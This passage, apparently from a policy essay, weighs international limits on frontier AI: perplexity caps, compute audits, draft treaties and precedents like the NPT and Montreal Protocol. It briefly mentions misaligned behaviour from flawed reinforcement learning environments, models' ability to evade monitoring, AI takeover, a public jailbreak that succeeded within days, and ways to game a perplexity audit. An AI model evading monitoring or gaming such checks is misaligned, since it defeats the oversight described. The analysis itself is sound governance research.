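In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed which measure to use. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

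log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss*, because it measures what a model learns in *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict text. It does not measure what the model learns afterwards from *reinforcement learning*, when it is rewarded for doing well at tasks such as writing code.

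Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could serve as a warning even when nobody knows what to test for. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts.

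On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader version of the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and said that OpenAI had paid "a real competitive cost" when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

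Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes the objections in detail.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability measure that Anthropic calculates. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could change their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic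 has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much the first objection matters. It covers 19 reasoning models with freely downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore have left about half of the progress in place (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The share could be higher under a real cap, because companies would put more effort into the methods that remained legal.

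OpenAI's history suggests that the effect of a cap would also vary greatly over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more useful. A cap set at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow that progress. Scores have improved rapidly since GPT-5.3, so a cap introduced now would slow OpenAI considerably more.

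Different companies' scores are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 140. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56, and the second model seems much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim thinks a simple comparison would treat Anthropic unfairly for this reason. An auditor can easily correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

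Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could correct and extend the limit later.

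Larsen and colleagues worry more about an *overhang*, meaning advances that accumulate while a limit is in force and companies can use all at once when it ends. Researchers forbidden to train a better model could still discover how to train one, and a rival could steal the discovery. A delay may still be worthwhile if the benefits of the extra time outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress. But the risk of an overhang is a reason to limit research as well as models, and to lift any limit gradually.

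The two chief scientists disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances after pretraining, and never proposed using it alone. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The effect on research speed is particularly hard to measure. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Parties to a treaty that limited research speed would therefore have plenty of room to disagree about the evidence.

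### Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors would start by counting chips. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced ones, so inspectors could compare factory records with the chips each party declares. They would have more trouble with chips sold before the agreement began or smuggled across borders.

Next they would look for data centres. The largest use about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a nuclear reactor produces, and their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Smaller sites are easier to hide. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example need roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes, and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

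At declared sites, inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers against the records and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody moves them. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. A developer could not easily disguise a large illegal run as a small legal one, because the fingerprints would differ.

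Larsen and Dean propose a simpler system that companies could begin using before any treaty exists. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours used.
2. People and AI systems classify each job according to whether it helps to improve capabilities, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit.
3. The company publishes the share of its compute that goes to each purpose.
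4. An independent auditor checks the published figures against the logs.

Larsen and Dean recognise that the classification in the second step is the weakest part. In much of reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, which looks similar to serving customers, and a company can train its next model on its customers' conversations. Safety research can also make models more capable. Larsen and Dean therefore count any job that improves capabilities as capability work, whatever else it achieves. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish the code and results of anything they call safety research, so that a company that hid capability research under that label would give it away to competitors.

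All these checks depend on knowing where the chips are. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. That includes rules that never mention compute, such as a required waiting period before a new model may do research.

The most serious practical objection to an agreement is therefore that a state could run a secret project. The usual reply is that frontier training needs too many chips, too much electricity and too many skilled people for a state to be confident of hiding it for long. Satellites, factory records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could each reveal it. This reply is good if a project needs 100,000 chips, but poor if 100 are enough.

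Algorithmic progress makes projects harder to detect by reducing the number of chips they need. At today's efficiency, training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take 16 H100s about 50 years. After three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under three months, and satellites would not find them. Research into better algorithms may also need only modest experiments, so inspectors might miss the work that makes small projects dangerous.

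The sceptic's premise is therefore too strong for large training runs, which inspectors could probably detect with methods that mostly exist or that engineers could plausibly build. It is much closer to the truth for research. An agreement that limited only large runs would provide time, but it would also need either limits on research or a way to make the world safer before small runs became dangerous.

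### Who would have to join, and what happens to violators

Any lasting agreement would have to include the United States and China, because their companies build the leading models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO. Countries that build chips or chip-making machines matter too, even if they train no frontier models.

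People disagree about whether it would help for one country to slow down first. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, thinks a slowdown by one country would not work. Lifland and colleagues say that the United States could, with almost no preparation, require its companies to slow down, and that this would also slow China because Chinese developers learn from American models and could steal American methods. The American lead might shrink without disappearing, which would leave time to negotiate. The plan would work less well if Chinese companies depended less on American work than Lifland and colleagues believe.

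Shulman and Armstrong worried that a violator might become too powerful to punish before anyone caught it. An agreement can lower this risk by setting its limits far below the level of danger, so that inspectors have time to notice a violation. Its parties could also make chips that stop working without a regularly renewed digital key, and hold the keys to one another's data centres so that any party could halt a violator's work at once. Finke cautiously assumes that no such system will be ready. Violators would then face sanctions or a referral to the United Nations Security Council, and a great power would keep its promise mainly to protect its reputation.

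*Benefit-sharing* gives countries another reason to join and stay. In the earlier example of two developers, mutual care becomes stable once the risk from going fast exceeds 20%. If the winner always gives the loser a tenth of its payoff, the prize for winning shrinks, and that threshold falls to about 11%.

A promise to share the benefits of advanced AI works only if a developer that cheats and wins still has to share them, which is doubtful. It is safer to provide benefits while the agreement is in force, such as access to advanced models, chips and medical discoveries, and to cut them off when a country breaks the rules. Countries without a frontier developer have the most to gain from such an offer. A leading state that expects to win the race has less reason to accept it, unless it fears that racing is dangerous or doubts its lead.

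### Three proposals

The strictest detailed plan is a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The treaty, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the treaty would ban a run of that size. People could keep using existing AI.

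To account for algorithmic progress, MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The low threshold allows for algorithms that need less computation, even though 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations at today's efficiency. The research ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce it, and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt such a treaty.

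The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario that is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, governments allow more development, but humanity makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Humanity also delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Under what the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction", each major power could destroy the others' AI hardware if the deal collapsed.

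Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, set out a third plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). It aims to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence, while encouraging AI tools that lack at least one of these. Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations and the running of a system at 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak output of 100,000 H100 chips. Chips would need digital licences, and developers of the most dangerous systems, those with all three traits, would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. The United States and China could start with national laws and turn them into a treaty later.

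These plans differ most in how they deal with progress in algorithms. MIRI would try to stop it, and the AI Futures Project would make it public so that no country could gain a secret lead. If a plan does neither quickly enough, its compute caps can end up too high, as Aguirre's did. In 2025 his caps seemed to leave only modest room above the frontier, but by the end of 2026 Anthropic was advancing the frontier with less than a tenth of the permitted training compute. Aguirre's liability rules would still apply below the cap, but the cap would need to be much lower to stop the systems it is meant to stop.

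A drawback of Plan A's openness is that a secret project can start from the best public methods and will need fewer chips to catch up. The plan's supporters have to hope that chip monitoring improves at least as quickly as the published methods, or that a secret project would be less decisive when many companies are well informed.

Larsen and Dean's cap on capability research is more modest than any of these. They think it would probably be too weak to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the extra year it might give them to put Plan A or MIRI's treaty in place.

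### When the limits would end

A government may hesitate to accept limits if it cannot see how they would end. Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none specifies the conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap by four standards: whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether similar conditions have worked before. No condition does well on all four. Everyone can tell when a fixed end date has arrived, but AI may still be dangerous then, and developers can spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is easy to check but provides little evidence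 about the stronger systems that would follow, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

A condition based on progress in preparation would track the danger best. Preparation includes research on controlling AI as well as society's readiness for cyberattacks and economic upheaval. MIRI's draft sets a similar condition, which requires scientific consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project that proceeds carefully. But experts may never agree on when such a condition has been met.

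A treaty that relaxes its limits once a system passes a clear test may relax them too early. Finke describes a system that skilled testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's article, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

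Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limits would apply immediately for five years, while a new international organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would have to approve those conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The other members would then have some time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up.

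This plan lets governments sign before they agree on what counts as safe. But a party that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties approve the conditions if unanimity seems unlikely. Limits that continued unless the parties voted to lift them would be safer still, but it would be harder to persuade governments to join.

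### Concentrated power and lost benefits

An authority that can decide who may train advanced AI could abuse that power by favouring some companies, spying on researchers or keeping the best systems for itself. Finke warns that a single global AI project could become more powerful than its member states, which is one reason governments may not want to create it. The objection is strongest against plans that put development in one place.

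Supporters can reply that a race also concentrates power, as Katzke and Futerman warn, and that the winner would have made no commitments to anyone. Some proposed agreements include protections against this. Finke's organisation could propose conditions but not impose them, and Plan A would spread advanced AI among dozens of companies. These protections make an agreement slower and harder to enforce, so its members would have to accept some extra risk from AI in return for a smaller risk of tyranny.

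Slower progress would also delay medical treatments, cheaper goods and scientific discoveries, and some people could die of diseases that faster AI would have cured. Advocates of an agreement answer that an accident could destroy the same benefits, and that limits on new models need not reduce the use of current ones. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving compute away from capability research raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

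The public may be willing to accept these losses. A poll by The Associated Press and NORC, which josefely quotes, found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast and only 8% think it is developing too slowly. But people who want slower progress in general may change their minds once they learn what they would lose under a particular limit. The losses grow with every year the limits last, which is another reason to settle how they will end.

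## How past agreements on dangerous technology have fared

The sceptic's third premise is that agreements of this kind have a poor record. The broadest evidence for it is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, which combined decades of research on international treaties and concluded that they have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Results can differ greatly between kinds of treaty, so it also helps to look at attempts to control particular dangers: the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

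### What treaties achieve on average

Hoffman's team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier says the team analysed 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

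The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade to child labour, so the team converted each result into a *Z-statistic*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour.

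The team also compared four ways of holding countries to their promises: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Enforcement means a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to achieve more, possibly because large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. If these findings carry over to AI, a treaty with excellent inspections but no penalties would achieve little, and a pact among a few powers would have better prospects than one negotiated by every country.

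The averages are weaker evidence of failure than they look. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, so it depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. A treaty that transformed a few countries could score lower than one that slightly changed a hundred. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties without a measurable effect may lack rigorous studies.

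A more basic difficulty is that countries choose which treaties to join. Suppose 90 of 100 countries don't want a weapon and sign a ban on it, while the other ten want it and refuse. Only those ten build it, so the ban looks perfectly effective even though it changed nothing. The bias can also make a treaty look harmful, since repressive governments may sign a human rights treaty to win diplomatic credit. Even the result on enforcement could partly reflect who signs, because a government accepts penalties more readily when it expects to comply.

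Countries may join agreements they would have followed anyway, and political scientists have tried to measure how much this self-selection matters. One dispute was over an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Beth Simmons had estimated that accepting the rule made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein allowed for self-selection and estimated 13 points. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that most of the gap came from other changes in von Stein's statistical model. When they held those constant, allowing for self-selection lowered the estimate only from 16.4 points to 12.9, though the lower figure was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Comparing similar countries that had and had not accepted the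 rule gave results close to Simmons's original estimates.

Simmons and Hopkins also argue that a government may sign a treaty because it already intends to comply, but the treaty may still restrain it years later, when breaking the promise has become tempting. Evidence that a treaty attracts willing members therefore doesn't prove that it has no effect on them.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority. No other country had any at the time. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plan to a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would be insufficient, so they proposed an authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium and run every plant with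 military uses. The authority would spread these plants among many countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the agreement collapsed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. His version denied the Soviet Union a veto over the punishment of violators and called for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

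In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission on atomic energy voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of atomic weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and hoped to use it as diplomatic leverage. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. The two sides also had to carry out the plan in steps, and any order would have favoured one of them. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that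 the plan would make the Soviet Union disclose its uranium resources and its secret research, its only two bargaining advantages, before the United States decided whether to continue.

An AI agreement would face the same problem with inspections and the order of steps. Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways AI is harder to control than atomic energy was. Private companies develop it, it already has great economic value, and its risks are harder to picture. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from more of them, but nobody has identified a comparable point of diminishing returns for AI. But today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and Stalin's Soviet Union did, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider their interests less opposed.

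The balance of power is also different. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two equally strong countries could have found a symmetrical bargain more easily. American AI models lead Chinese ones by months, so neither side would be giving up a monopoly. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Near-equality may therefore help countries agree on fair terms while also making those terms harder to keep.

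The Baruch Plan is the strongest example for sceptics of coordination, since rival powers saw an enormous danger and failed to agree. But it is only one example, from the start of the Cold War, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. It is also evidence that governments will at least consider radical limits on a powerful technology. Zaidi and Dafoe find that many of the officials and scientists involved were sincere, although others saw the negotiations mainly as propaganda.

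### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, counted nine in 2021, even though dozens of countries had the money and skill to build them. Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) give it much of the credit.

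The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. More than 190 countries have joined. By 2021 only North Korea had withdrawn, three years before its first test, and no country had built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining.

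The inspections failed badly early on in Iraq, which was a member. In 1991, during the Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than enough for a bomb. Experts later judged that it might have been less than a year from a test. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites Iraq declared. The IAEA then began looking for undeclared sites as well, and in 1997 it approved a protocol with stronger inspection rights, which 133 countries had adopted by 2021. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors under an AI treaty would probably make similar mistakes at first, and the treaty's members might have less time to learn from them.

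Researchers disagree about how much the NPT achieved. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful attempt to account for countries' self-selection into the treaty is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to join in each year and compared members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

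A nearly sixfold difference would make the NPT a large success, but the comparison is reliable only if the researchers can measure how much each government wanted a bomb, and governments that want one have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The NPT therefore probably reduced proliferation, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

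CSIS describes how the treaty could restrain even a government that wants a bomb. Leaders who want nuclear weapons may come to power after their predecessors have joined. They could withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to countries that might impose sanctions or attack. An AI agreement could similarly restrain a government if a more cautious predecessor had signed it.

Other forces also held back nuclear proliferation. The United States protected many of its allies, which reduced their need for their own bombs, and both superpowers pressed their allies to stay non-nuclear. The superpowers also had a strong interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because it did not limit their own arsenals. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. The NPT is therefore good evidence that leading powers can cooperate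 to keep a technology from spreading, but poor evidence that they will restrain themselves, as an agreement on the pace of AI development would require.

Past success also doesn't guarantee that the treaty will last. *One Year In*, in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes signs that American policy under President Trump is weakening the wider system that limits nuclear weapons.

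### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has almost no means of checking compliance. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may keep dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research. The treaty created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

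The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Matthew Meselson and colleagues could not investigate until the early 1990s, when they showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

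By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. The violation had lasted as long as the treaty had been in force, and a leak and a defector did more to expose it than the treaty did.

The lack of inspections harmed trust on both sides. Ken Alibek, another senior figure in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States was also cheating. The United States had ended its offensive programme, but without inspections it had no good way to prove this. Negotiators spent years in the 1990s working on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors could expose military and commercial secrets and would still miss determined cheats.

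The treaty may have had some benefit. Almost every country has joined it and no government openly defends having biological weapons, which probably makes it harder to recruit scientists, buy equipment and train soldiers for such a programme. But the United States decided to give up these weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. President Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The treaty also failed to stop the country that valued biological weapons most.

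This is the most worrying precedent for limits on AI research. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and inspectors would have similar trouble telling AI safety research from capability research.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As the science improved and substitutes appeared, governments tightened the agreement to a complete phase-out. Members have since eliminated about 98% of the substances it controls.

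Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports how much CFC it produces and trades. Scientists can check the reported total because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where instruments can measure them. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. A secret AI project would produce no comparable global signal.

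Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. According to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, Newman told scientists that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. In northern countries outside the Arctic, summer radiation that causes sunburn would have more than doubled by 2060. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the Montreal Protocol would prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

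The simulation also shows the danger of waiting for clear signs of harm. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays constant until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years. Someone who watched only that region would have seen no reason to act until it was too late, because CFCs remain in the air for decades. Fortunately, scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, which gave governments an earlier warning.

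These figures overstate what the treaty achieved, since they compare the actual world with one in which no government ever acted. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries had restricted CFC spray cans by the end of the 1970s, and more restrictions would surely have followed as skin cancer rates rose. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country took part. The United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it had good reason to act alone and even more reason to bring others along.

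Poorer countries had less to gain from giving up CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol gave them extra time and a fund to pay for substitutes. It also banned members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend incentives like these when fear of a shared danger is not enough. Industry resistance also weakened, because DuPont, the largest producer, expected to make money from the substitutes.

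The Montreal Protocol shows that global agreements on technology can work, but it had unusually favourable conditions. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, whereas a company that stops building more capable AI has no obvious substitute to sell. It could sell safer or more specialised systems, as Aguirre hopes, but customers may prefer a rival's more capable ones.

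### When researchers and companies restrain themselves

Like governments, private researchers and companies can make agreements. For *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Jia Yuan Loke, a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, looked for cases in which they had worked together to reduce a technology's risks with little government involvement. Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether it involved technology, and whether it addressed harm to outsiders. Seven seemed similar enough to AI, and six of those had enough information for further study.

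The two most successful cases were Leo Szilárd's campaign to keep nuclear research from Germany in 1939 and 1940, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The other cases, from nanotechnology and biology, included attempts by journals to restrict dangerous papers and by suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

Loke found that five conditions seemed to make self-governance more likely:

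- *A danger people take seriously.* Scientists had alarming experiments or a war in front of them. An effort in nanotechnology, where the danger seemed remote, failed.
- *A threat of regulation.* The scientists at Asilomar wanted to avoid rules written by outsiders, and attempts in biology multiplied after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Szilárd's campaign succeeded without such a threat.
- *A small field.* Szilárd could contact many of the leading physicists personally, and four companies controlled 80% of the market for synthetic DNA.
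- *Gatekeepers.* Journals could hold back papers, and large drug companies could press their DNA suppliers to screen orders.
- *Support from respected scientists.* A few were enough. Some famous biologists, including James Watson, opposed the Asilomar recommendations.

Governments often adopted private rules. For example, the US National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its funding. But government involvement did not always make the rules stricter. The US health department's guidance on DNA screening was weaker than either of the standards that companies had already written.

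Loke calls the scores highly subjective and doubts that lessons from six cases, many of them in biotechnology, will apply elsewhere. The search focused on separate, identifiable efforts, so it probably missed industries that had developed good habits gradually. Loke also started from cases in which people at least tried to govern themselves. To know how much the five conditions matter, someone would also have to count the small fields with respected leaders and worried members where nobody tried.

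### Whether AI meets the conditions

Loke's conditions and the four treaties together suggest what helps an agreement succeed. AI has some of these advantages and lacks others.

| Condition | Example | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A danger people take seriously | Ozone hole | Partly, since experts disagree about the worst risks |
| A threat of regulation or penalties | Trade limits on CFCs | Partly, since governments can punish companies more easily than great powers |
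| Few participants | Synthetic DNA suppliers | Yes at the frontier, but less so as costs fall |
| Gatekeepers | Scientific journals | Yes, especially the makers of advanced chips |
| Support from respected scientists | Asilomar | Yes, though others disagree with them |
| Violations that others can detect | CFCs in the air | Yes for large training runs, mostly no for research |
| Restraint that costs little | Substitutes for CFCs | No |

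No condition in the table guarantees success. The Baruch Plan failed even though the atomic bomb's danger was already clear. An agreement also doesn't need every condition, since the NPT has lasted for decades without its own enforcement body. CSIS argues that inspections still made enforcement more likely, because they helped other countries decide when to apply sanctions or threaten force. Hoffman finds that oversight and transparency achieve little on their own, but inspections can be very useful if someone is willing to act on the results.

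AI's clearest advantage is that it has few frontier developers, and two governments have authority over nearly all of them. The first agreement could therefore be among the smallest in Hoffman's sense. Companies in the chip supply chain would also be better gatekeepers than journals, because AI companies can keep their best methods secret but cannot train large models without chips. But chipmakers profit from every sale, so they would lose more by withholding chips than a journal loses by delaying a paper. Governments would probably have to require them to help.

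The most serious disadvantage for an AI agreement is that governments and companies would have to give up much more than most parties to past agreements did. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers thought had little use, and the world gave up chemicals that industry could replace. Many countries that renounced nuclear weapons already had a powerful ally to protect them, while several that felt they needed them most built them anyway. Frontier AI could bring enormous profits and perhaps a decisive military advantage.

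The record therefore suggests that agreements tend to fail when the parties badly want what they are giving up and can hide a violation, which is a narrower premise than the sceptic's. Both conditions apply to secret AI research, but only the first applies strongly to the largest training runs. An agreement on those runs could also require less than the nuclear and biological treaties did, because it could delay a technology without banning it forever. The parties would give up much less by waiting, provided that no rival uses the delay to gain a lead that the others can never close.

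## What companies and governments have agreed on AI so far

AI has its own short record of attempts at restraint, and many of them are announcements that are easy to mistake for agreements. It helps to sort them by what they commit anyone to:

- A *call* asks others to act and commits nobody.
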